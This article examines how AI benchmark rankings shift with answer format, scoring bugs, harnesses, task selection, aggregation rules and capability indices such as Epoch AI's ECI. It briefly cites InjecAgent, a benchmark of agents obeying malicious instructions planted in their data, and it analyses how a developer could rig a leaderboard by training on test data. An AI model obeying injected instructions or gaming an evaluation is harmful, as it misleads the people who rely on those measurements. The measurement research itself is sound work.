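Accepting only one answer format can change how models rank, even when the prompt stays the same. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles like those in ARC-AGI but simpler. They asked for each answer as a grid of digits in a particular layout. Some models added brackets or separated the rows with slashes, and those answers were wrong under the official scoring rule. When the researchers accepted any readable grid, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, passing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed at 66.0%. They considered the effect on their overall results small.

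Other scorers leave unreadable answers out of the average. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 22 models on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its data. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%, so the score for the model with the lowest share covers less than 40% of the test. Wang and colleagues also calculated each score with all invalid outputs counted as failures, and again with all of them counted as successes. For that model, the two results are 61 points apart.

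A tester can also ask for a different kind of answer. *PotARCin* (2026) gave four models puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and asked for the usual output grid. It also tested the models on the same rules in five other ways, which it calls definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion.

| Model | Output grid | Definition | Inversion | All five other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
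| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 85.8% | 38.6% |

Claude ranks second on output grids, first on inversion and last on passing all five forms, although its last place is uncertain because Kimi is only one point ahead. Switching between these forms changes what the model has to work out, whereas accepting a grid with extra brackets does not. For example, a person can often continue a pattern without being able to define it, so a low score on definitions may reflect a real gap in understanding.

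### Reformatting that never reached the model

A software error can leave a benchmark score unchanged after reformatting, which a tester may mistake for robustness. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes such an error in a check of five safety benchmarks on two small open models. One of the changes was to give the answer options new labels, but the program stored the new label style in a field that the newer scoring code never read. As a result, every supposedly relabelled prompt in two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, was identical to the original.

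While fixing this error, Li and colleagues introduced another. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language, the new scorer looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens (the short units of text a language model reads and writes). On most questions neither word was there, so the scorer gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common answer. As a result, every reformatting had a measured effect of exactly zero. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

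Scoring errors can also make a model seem more sensitive to format than it is. In an earlier version of the audit, the software could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's responses on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. When a new format changed the style of the responses, it also changed how many the software could read, so the measured effect came largely from the software.

Li and colleagues recommend comparing the prompts that the scorer uses and requiring that software can read at least 95% of answers. Another sensible check is to include a change that should alter the score, but this would have misled them on ToxiGen because their edits reversed the correct answers. The score changed even though the scorer's predictions did not. A case study of two models can't establish how common such errors are, but it shows that a reported sensitivity of zero needs supporting evidence.

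### The same puzzles as text and as images

Most evaluations of ARC-AGI present each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, whereas people see coloured squares. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only GPT-4. Beger and colleagues repeated the comparison with three reasoning models. The table gives the share of all 480 puzzles in each case. For the last column, the researchers judged whether the model had stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended, even if its grid was wrong.

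| Model | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, image | Correct grid, image with Python | Intended rule, image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The same change of format lowers the score of OpenAI's o3 by more than 70 points. After the change, Claude is ahead of Gemini by only about five puzzles when the models are scored on their grids, but Gemini is well ahead on the same images when they are scored on their rules. The models often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object, so many of their failures on images came from perception rather than reasoning.

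Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested finding a rule separately from applying it. They showed three models the examples from ARC-AGI puzzles as text or as images, asked for the rule, and then had the model apply it in text. Every model scored 3 to 3.5 points higher when the examples were images rather than text. When the models applied a rule to images instead of text, all three did much worse, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 45.5% to 25.0%. The models' ranking didn't change, but o4-mini's lead over Gemini 2.5 shrank from almost seven points to just over one.

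Smaller changes in format also affect scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing grids as text. Plain comma-separated values worked best. Poor choices lowered performance by about 10%, and compact notations such as lists of coordinates lowered it substantially more. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave models the same questions as plain text and as images of that text, and most scored lower on the images. Models that reasoned better in plain text were not reliably better at handling the change.

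Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with ten symbols such as "!" and "&", which should have made no difference, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. Some models' rules on ConceptARC did depend on the digits, for example by treating a colour as "larger" because its code was a higher number. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 may read rows of punctuation less accurately than rows of digits. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate the two explanations, because the characters would stay familiar.

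### When a new format makes the task easier

Reformatting a task tests robustness only if the task stays the same. The new version must keep all the information in the old one, so that a simple program could convert it back. Digits, symbols and coloured squares can all be converted into one another this way. The reformatting must also not reveal any part of the solution. Writing 3,233 as 53 × 61 is just as easy to reverse, but it gives away the answer if the task is to find the number's prime factors.

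*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared several ways of presenting the opening screens of two ARC-AGI-3 games to a model. The original version, a long dump of the grid with tables of its components, scored 3 out of 28 on a test of how well the model understood the screen. The best version, which scored 25, combined an image with a short text listing relations between objects that ordinary software had worked out in advance. The improvement shows that the model's difficulty lay mainly in perception. But the 22-point gain includes work that the software did for the model, since ARC-AGI-3 players are meant to find the objects themselves.

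The distinction is less clear for text and images. A short program can convert between them, so by the invariance theorem a puzzle's complexity is nearly the same in both. But the theorem is about program length, not how well a particular model copes with each format. Each format gives some information directly and leaves the model to work out the rest. Neighbouring squares are visibly adjacent in an image but may be dozens of tokens apart in text. Text gives the exact value of each square, which a model may misread in an image.

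This is why no format is neutral between systems with different inputs. On ConceptARC, people saw images and scored 73%. They beat o3 by 67 points when it also had to use images, but o3 beat them by four when it was given text. Giving people rows of digits, which Beger and colleagues note nobody has tried, would also make the inputs equal but would favour the model. The remaining option, letting each solver use the format that suits it best, is a reasonable way to compare what people and models can achieve with suitable equipment, but the tester has to decide what equipment to allow. Müller's objection to natural reference machines applies here in practice, since every description of a puzzle assigns some symbols to its parts.

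### Tools, scaffolds and token budgets

Tools and reasoning effort can also reverse a ranking. In the ConceptARC experiments, o3 beat o4-mini on text by 77.1% to 70.8% when neither could run Python code. When both could, o4-mini led by 77.7% to 75.6%. More reasoning effort, which lets a model spend more tokens before it answers, raised o4-mini's score on text without tools from 52.1% to 70.8%. On images, the same increase didn't raise o3's score unless it could also run code. The measured effect of one setting can therefore depend on the others.

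Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked at harnesses on a larger scale. They analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 harnesses. (They counted the same model at two effort settings as two models.) They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the formula

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/k + R/(nk)).

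M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance due to some models suiting particular tasks, H is the variance due to some models suiting particular harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses n tasks and k harnesses. Adding tasks reduces T/n and R/(nk) but not H/k. If M and H are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness or 0.8 with four, however many tasks the test has.

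Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on all nine benchmarks. For rankings of models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. The lowest figure was for Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, and an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. They also estimated the agreement between rankings of the same models under two different harnesses, which was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

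These figures are very uncertain because they come from existing leaderboards, where many combinations of model and harness are missing and each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. Still, the contrast between systems and models appears on every benchmark. A leaderboard that helps buyers choose a system can be a poor guide to which model is more capable.

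### Averaging over formats or taking the best

Hardy and colleagues treat the fit between a model and its harness as signal when the aim is to choose a system and as error when it is to rank models. Researchers who study prompts disagree along the same lines. Hua and colleagues regard most sensitivity to wording as a fault of the evaluation. On this view, each format is an imperfect measure, so the tester should average over several.

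The opposing view is that sensitivity to format is part of the capability being measured. A person who can add should be able to add numbers written across the page or down it, and a capable system should likewise handle any reasonable format. One argument for this view is that training a model can reduce the sensitivity, so some of it must come from the model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews training methods meant to reduce sensitivity to wording. *TokenSwap* (2026), which tested 42 models on text with some of the content replaced by images, reduced the gap between text and images through training.

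Each view is right about some of the evidence. Marking a correct grid wrong because of its brackets is a measurement error. GPT-5.2's trouble with unfamiliar symbols is a weakness of the model, since the symbols kept all the information in the task and the scoring rule was the same. In other cases, whether a format effect counts as an error or a weakness depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose model A scores 90 in one format and 50 in another, while model B scores 75 in both. A has the higher best score, 90 to 75, but B has the higher average, 75 to 70.

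The 90 is the relevant score for an upper bound on A's capability. If A can solve the tasks in one format, its failures in the other don't show that it lacks the ability, so they count as measurement error. Averaging is the wrong way to remove this error, because it works when errors raise the score about as often as they lower it, and an awkward format mostly lowers it. The tester should look for the best format for each model separately, because experiments have found no prompt format that is consistently best for all models.

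An average across formats suits a forecast of how well a model will serve people who don't tune their prompts. These people will run into A's failures in the second format, so the score should include sensitivity to format. The average should weight each format by how often people use it. A overtakes B once the first format accounts for more than 62.5% of use, so the ranking still depends on the choice of weights.

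Taking the best score across formats can overstate a model's ability. A model may score well in one format because of a mistake in the test setup. In one of Li and colleagues' early runs, the correct options always came first in the list, and a model scored 100% on TruthfulQA. Luck can also raise the best score. A model that scores 0 or 100 on a game with equal probability averages 50, but the better of two runs averages 75. To avoid this, a tester can use one set of tasks to choose the format and report the model's score on another.

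Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a new harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with it on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the official setup. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Reruns alone can't explain the gain. The better of two scores is never more than their sum, so two runs averaging 13.33% would give at most about 27%.

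Before that harness existed, the best known score would have been a very poor estimate of what the model could do. Even a thorough search of formats shows only that a model can do at least as well as its best score so far. To claim an upper bound, a tester also needs a reason to think no untried format would raise the score much.

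## How the choice and weighting of tasks changes rankings

After testers settle the format of each task, they still have to choose which tasks to use. This leaves two kinds of uncertainty in a score, and adding more tasks reduces only one of them.

Sampling error shrinks as more tasks are added. If a system can solve half of all tasks of some type, its score on a random sample of them will usually be a few points above or below 50%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p and n tasks. When p is one half, it is 0.05 for 100 tasks and 0.025 for 400, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

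Adding tasks to a test doesn't reduce uncertainty about which population of tasks to sample. System A from the opening example solves 80% of programming problems and 40% of translation problems, while B solves 50% and 60%. If programming makes up half of the population and translation the rest, A's true score is 60% and B's is 55%. If programming makes up 30%, A's is 52% and B's is 57%. A test with a million tasks could measure either pair of scores almost exactly, but we would still have to choose which pair to use.

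Few benchmarks have a well-defined population of tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) calls benchmark tasks a convenience sample rather than a representative sample of all the challenges that matter. The standard error of such a benchmark describes how much the score would vary if its designers collected more tasks the same way.

Different ways of collecting tasks can give very different rankings. Hardy and colleagues compared nine agent benchmarks using Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ ranged from −0.404, for AssistantBench and a short version of SWE-bench Verified, to 0.587, for ScienceAgentBench and the airline tasks of τ-bench. The first two benchmarks therefore rank only about 30% of model pairs in the same order, and the last two about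 79%. Some of the disagreement is noise, since only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of any of these rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's special advantage on any one benchmark then affects its ranking less. But this projection treats the nine as a sample from a wider population of current agent benchmarks, and someone who cares about other tasks has no reason to accept that population as the relevant one.

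### Small subsets that reproduce a ranking

Testing agents is expensive, so several groups have looked for small sets of tasks that give the same ranking as a full benchmark. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks at random from each of their nine benchmarks, or 135 of the 1,117 tasks, and repeated the draw 500 times. The rankings had a mean rank correlation of 0.932 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. But the same model came first in only about 83% of the draws, and the average model moved about four places.

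Even fewer tasks can be enough to approximate a benchmark's ranking. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks. Three representative tasks per benchmark recovered its ranking with a mean correlation of about 0.923. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks are much alike, and 0.75 for CyberGym, whose tasks vary more.

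When testers use only some of a benchmark's tasks, their choice affects how closely the ranking matches the full benchmark's. Ndzomga compared several rules for selecting tasks from eight agent benchmarks. None of the rules used results from the agents to be ranked. Rankings based on tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had an average rank correlation of 0.910 with the full-benchmark rankings. The average was 0.894 for the easiest tasks, 0.816 for random tasks and 0.638 for the hardest.

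A task separates agents best when about half of them can solve it. In a standard model from educational testing, the information a task gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 when p is 5%. If nearly every agent fails a task, the few successes may be luck. The easiest tasks did well mainly because these benchmarks contain so many hard tasks that the easiest were often also the ones of middling difficulty.

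Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected roughly a third as faulty. One programming task, for example, required log messages in a format not given in the instructions, so a correct solution failed.

None of these results can show that the full benchmark contains the right tasks. A random 100 of 1,000 programming problems would probably reproduce the full set's ranking very well, but that ranking could still be wrong for translation. As Hardy and colleagues point out, a high correlation shows that the subset keeps the information in the benchmark, not that the ranking is valid. Ndzomga's rule also drops the tasks that almost no agent can solve yet, which is a drawback when monitoring for dangerous capabilities because a large jump in ability would show most clearly on those tasks.

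A comparison with new tasks is more informative. Hardy and colleagues compared their nine-benchmark average with four agent benchmarks they had left out. The mean τ was 0.463, which means the rankings agreed on about 73% of model pairs. A fitted estimate of each model's overall ability agreed more closely, with a τ of 0.789. Each comparison covered only six to 20 models. The four benchmarks also mostly test programming and tool use, so agreement with them is evidence about a somewhat wider range of tasks, but not about every task a regulator might care about.

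### Rank intervals and the removal test

A leaderboard with a single rank for each model doesn't show how much that rank varies from task to task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) replace the single rank with a range. On each task, they test every pair of models for a statistically significant difference. Among 20 models, one that does significantly worse than 3 others and significantly better than 12 could rank anywhere from 4th to 8th.

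They then predict the model's rank on a new task by collecting the intervals from all the existing tasks, sorting the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and cutting off the extremes of both lists. If the old and new tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the new task is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order. The resulting range therefore covers the model's true rank on the new task with a probability of at least 1 minus the sum of two error rates, one for the intervals on single tasks and one for the cut.

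Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 machine-learning models on 51 datasets of tabular data. They set the two error rates at 5% and 50%, so each range has at least a 45% chance of containing the model's rank on a new dataset. A stronger guarantee would require wider ranges. In their simulations, adding tasks did not make the ranges narrower, because the ranges reflect real differences between tasks as well as sampling error. The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, so it would not apply to a dataset of photographs.

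Another check is to find the smallest number of tasks whose removal would change the winner. Suppose one model beats another by 19 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. It leads by 1 point on average, but would trail by 1 point without the first task. That number as a share of all tasks, here 10%, is called the breakdown point.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied this test to ten public leaderboards, covering areas from language to audio and time series. He compared up to 20 leading models on each and called a lead fragile if it failed any of three tests:

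- The breakdown point is above 20%.
- The leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- The average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks.

The 1-point lead in the example fails all three. On the real leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons failed at least one. Oh looked most closely at MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using results from Stanford's HELM project. Fragile leads were most common among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim a record. They were about as common with all 57 subjects as with only seven.

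A lead counts as fragile if it fails just one test, so more leads count as fragile than under any single test. But on MMLU, more than 30% of leads remained fragile when Oh relaxed any one of the limits. The removal test is also a worst case, because it drops the tasks on which the leader did best. It shows whether deliberately choosing tasks against the leader could change the winner, but not how likely an ordinary redesign is to do so. Because it only removes tasks, it also cannot show the effect of adding tasks that the designers left out.

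### Tasks as voters

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks, the aggregation rule can decide the winner. In this example, three models take three tests:

| Model | Programming | Translation | Geometry | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 95 | 30 | 58.3 | 50 |
| Q | 60 | 65 | 35 | 53.3 | 60 |
| R | 70 | 40 | 45 | 51.7 | 45 |

P has the highest mean and Q has the highest median. But R beats both on programming and geometry, so R wins if models are compared in pairs by majority vote, with one vote per test.

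Each task can be treated as a voter and each model as a candidate, much as Alexander treated environments as voters. He escaped Arrow's impossibility theorem by having infinitely many voters, but a benchmark has only finitely many tasks. The theorem states that with a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule turns every possible set of votes into a complete ranking without cycles.
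- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, that candidate ranks higher.
- The order of any two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter determines the result whatever the others prefer.

The second and fourth conditions are hard to give up, because a model that is better on every task should rank higher, and if one task decides the whole ranking, the other tasks have no effect. Most rules therefore violate the first or third condition.

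Pairwise majority, which places one model above another if it does better on most tasks, can fail to produce a winner. Suppose one task ranks the models P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q on two tasks, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two.

Mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task, always gives a ranking but breaks the third condition. Suppose P beats Q on three tasks out of five, so its win rate is 60% to Q's 40%. A new model, S, then joins the leaderboard, coming last on the three tasks that P wins and between Q and P on the other two. P has now won six of its ten comparisons and Q seven, so Q moves ahead, although neither model's own results have changed.

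Arrow's theorem does not apply to the mean and the median, because they use the size of each score as well as the order. But they require a point on one task to be worth as much as a point on any other. Suppose stricter marking halves every translation score in the table above. R then has the highest mean, at 45, and P has the highest median, at 47.5. R still wins by majority, because halving the scores does not change the order on any test.

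Testers therefore have to choose which weakness to accept. A rule based on order works without conversion when tasks use different units, such as accuracy and running time. But when the scores are comparable, it discards useful information, because it treats a win by 1 point like a win by 50.

### The cost of rigging a leaderboard

Aggregation rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's test data, and asked how many tasks the training would have to cover to put that model first. Training on test data in this way is like bribing voters in an election to move one candidate up.

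When models are ranked by mean score, a developer's best strategy is to start with the tasks that have the most room for improvement and continue until the total gain covers the gap. A model that trails by 5 points on average over 57 subjects is 285 points behind in total. If training can add 50 points in each of its weakest subjects, six subjects are enough. Under mean win rate, a large gain on one task helps only to the extent that the model overtakes rivals on that task, so the developer usually has to improve on many tasks.

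Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks each model on two leaderboards would need to be trained on, assuming that training on a task raises the model's score there to 100%. The leaderboards were HELM's version of MMLU, with 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with 4,507 models. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
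|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig on both leaderboards, but the order of the other rules differed between them. The paper also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks needed to rig a ranking under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, since ordinary optimisation software found the exact answer for both leaderboards.

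The assumptions favour the developer, because in practice training on test data may raise scores less than assumed and can harm performance elsewhere. The estimates are also for a typical model, and one already near the top would need fewer tasks. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, but in 2025 it adopted mean scores for a newer leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which other models are included.

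A rule that resists rigging by giving little weight to sudden gains on a few tasks also gives little weight to such gains when they are real. If a model became much better at computer hacking and nothing else, its mean win rate over a broad benchmark would barely change, though the gain might call for a response under a safety policy.

### When correlated scores settle the ranking

All this would matter much less if the same models did well on nearly every task. To see why, suppose one model leads another by g + sᵢ points on task i, where g is a general advantage and sᵢ is the part peculiar to that task. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the overall lead is

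g + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

If the general advantage g is 20 points and no task-specific difference sᵢ is below −10, the first model wins by at least 10 points under every weighting. Changing the weights can reverse the order only if some task-specific differences are negative enough to cancel the general advantage.

There is good evidence that some models have a large general advantage over others. Shi and colleagues analyzed 54 benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between systems. A single component explained most of the variation. They also found that 12 benchmarks could represent the other 42, each of which had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. A tester who compares a leading model with a much weaker one can usually ignore the task weights.

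Averaging probably accounts for part of this agreement. In a simple model where general ability contributes one unit of variance to each task and independent peculiarities contribute two, ability explains a third of the variance on single tasks and two thirds on averages of four. The benchmarks in this evaluation average more than 100 tasks each, which would raise the share to about 98% in the same model. Any two benchmarks would then rank the systems almost identically. But it took 12 benchmarks to represent the rest, and some tests of specialised skills, such as FinanceAgent, were hard to predict from the others. This suggests that whole benchmarks also have peculiarities, which adding more tasks of the same kind will not average out.

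Other collections of results show a weaker common factor. *Messier* (2026) examined up to 169 models on up to 28 benchmarks, and its first component explained between 25.0% and 33.5% of the variance, depending on how many models a benchmark had to have results for to be included. *BenchScope* (2026) found that this share varied widely even within programming, with 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5% on BigCodeBench. The choice of models may partly explain the differences. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wide range of ability makes the common factor look large. Among models of similar ability, it is small and the peculiarities matter more.

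Changing a few tasks can be enough to reverse the ranking of two leading systems. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 77 tasks in building 3D games. GPT 5.6 Sol came first with 72.49% and Claude Opus 5 second with 71.75%, each in its developer's own harness. GPT led on animation, physics, and particles and shaders, while Claude led on scene construction, user interfaces, editor operations and miscellaneous tasks. If the designers had replaced four of the 12 particle and shader tasks with scene construction tasks, and both systems had kept their average in each category, Claude would have come first. The gap is probably also within sampling error, since each system had one attempt at each task.

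Specialised training can also break the correlation, by raising g on a few tasks and leaving it unchanged on the rest. Training on test data is the extreme case, but building a model for one job in good faith has the same effect. *BenchScope* found a component on BigCodeBench that separated small models trained specifically for code from large general ones. This component explained only 1.5% of the variance, but that figure depends on how many such specialists are in the sample and doesn't limit how far a single specialist can depart from the usual pattern.

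The correlations may not hold for new kinds of system either, because they describe only the systems tested so far. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component in *BenchScope* separated agents from before 2025 from later ones almost perfectly, which the paper attributes to a change in how agents navigate a codebase. Zhou and colleagues found a sharper break when they changed how agents worked. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GPT 5.6 Sol in both coding harnesses the models shared, but when the models had to operate the game editor through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in ByteDance's UI-TARS harness, GPT scored 23.11% and Kimi 8.77%, a gap that their coding scores did not predict.

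### Rankings are more stable than scores

The argument from correlation is about how systems rank, but a capability threshold depends on their absolute scores. If a new set of tasks is harder for every system, they can all keep their ranks while some drop below the threshold.

Ndzomga measured the stability of rankings and scores by using subsets of tasks to predict results on the full benchmark. With the best rule for selecting tasks on each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, whether the agents to be predicted were chosen at random, came later or used an unfamiliar harness. The share of variation in scores that the subsets could predict fell from 0.90 in the easiest of these conditions to 0.54 in the hardest. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine of their benchmarks, and the reliability of scores was near zero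 on several. They advise against using these data for absolute scores.

Designers can also deliberately raise or lower scores through their choice of tasks. The best models scored above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran. To build a harder test from the same material, they kept only tasks on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of their attempts, then removed the faulty ones. The result was Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks. The best system they tested on it, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 28.0%. Any of the 13 easy benchmarks would have triggered a policy that required action at 50%, but Harbor-Index would not have.

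## Capability indices and time horizons

A model that solves 90% of the tasks in one benchmark may solve fewer than 30% of those in another. To compare such results, researchers need to know how hard each benchmark is. A capability index estimates this from the scores and gives each model a single number, adjusted for the difficulty of its tests.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Their formula is

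expected score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals one half at zero, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A steeper slope makes the score change faster around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The models didn't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as there was enough overlap.

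In a simple example, model M scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, while model N scores 88% and 50%. If both slopes are 1, the formula reproduces all four scores when M has a capability of 1 and N has 2, and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and the hard one has 2. Model P takes only the hard benchmark and scores 62%, which gives it a capability of 2.5. The formula predicts that P would score 92% on the easy benchmark.

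Other values fit equally well. Predictions depend only on α · (C − D), so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Neither does multiplying them all by 20 and dividing every slope by 20. The table gives three versions of the example.

| | Original scale | M at 130, N at 150 | M at 0, N at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1 | 130 | 0 |
| Model N | 2 | 150 | 100 |
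| Model P | 2.5 | 160 | 150 |
| Easy benchmark | 0 | 110 | −100 |
| Hard benchmark | 2 | 150 | 100 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

All three columns predict the same scores, but a value of 150 belongs to N in one and to P in another. In all three, P is half as far above N as N is above M. The scores determine only the relative sizes of these gaps, so researchers have to choose two values to fix the scale. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

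### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore as capable as GPT-5 on the index's benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning the best models are not close to full marks. Each must give a score between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings based on head-to-head contests. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about capability.

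Benchmarks differ in their influence on the ECI, even though nobody sets their weights by hand. As an example, Epoch compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model therefore needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without changing the questions.

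Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a model's ECI can change without new results for that model. Suppose a new benchmark lowers N's estimated capability on the original scale from 2 to 1.8 and leaves M and P unchanged. N is an anchor and must stay at 150, so each original unit is now worth 25 ECI points instead of 20. P rises from 160 to 167.5, and a threshold at 165 would now apply to it.

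Updates have also reversed the order of real models. In an earlier Epoch AI table, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 153.99 to 152.03. In a later one, after changes to both the data and the statistical method, GPT-5.2 led by 153.31 to 153.06. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

Epoch gives a 90% interval for every model except the two anchors, whose values are fixed. Claude Fable 5, for example, has an ECI of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress. Like a benchmark's standard error, the interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of tests.

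### What a single number hides

The correlation between benchmark scores supports using a single number for capability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high across fields (0.68) as within them (0.79). But the formula's errors differ systematically between model families. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires image understanding. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

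Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Each uses the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates a model's capability only from its scores in that field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering index, Claude scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra scores 164. Only GPT-6 Astra would therefore reach a threshold of 165 on the general index, and only Claude would reach it on the software index.

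Whether an index includes a field can matter more than how much weight it gives that field. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so, like mean win rate, it would barely change if a model improved only at hacking. Epoch therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate cyber index.

A high ECI also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECIs, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

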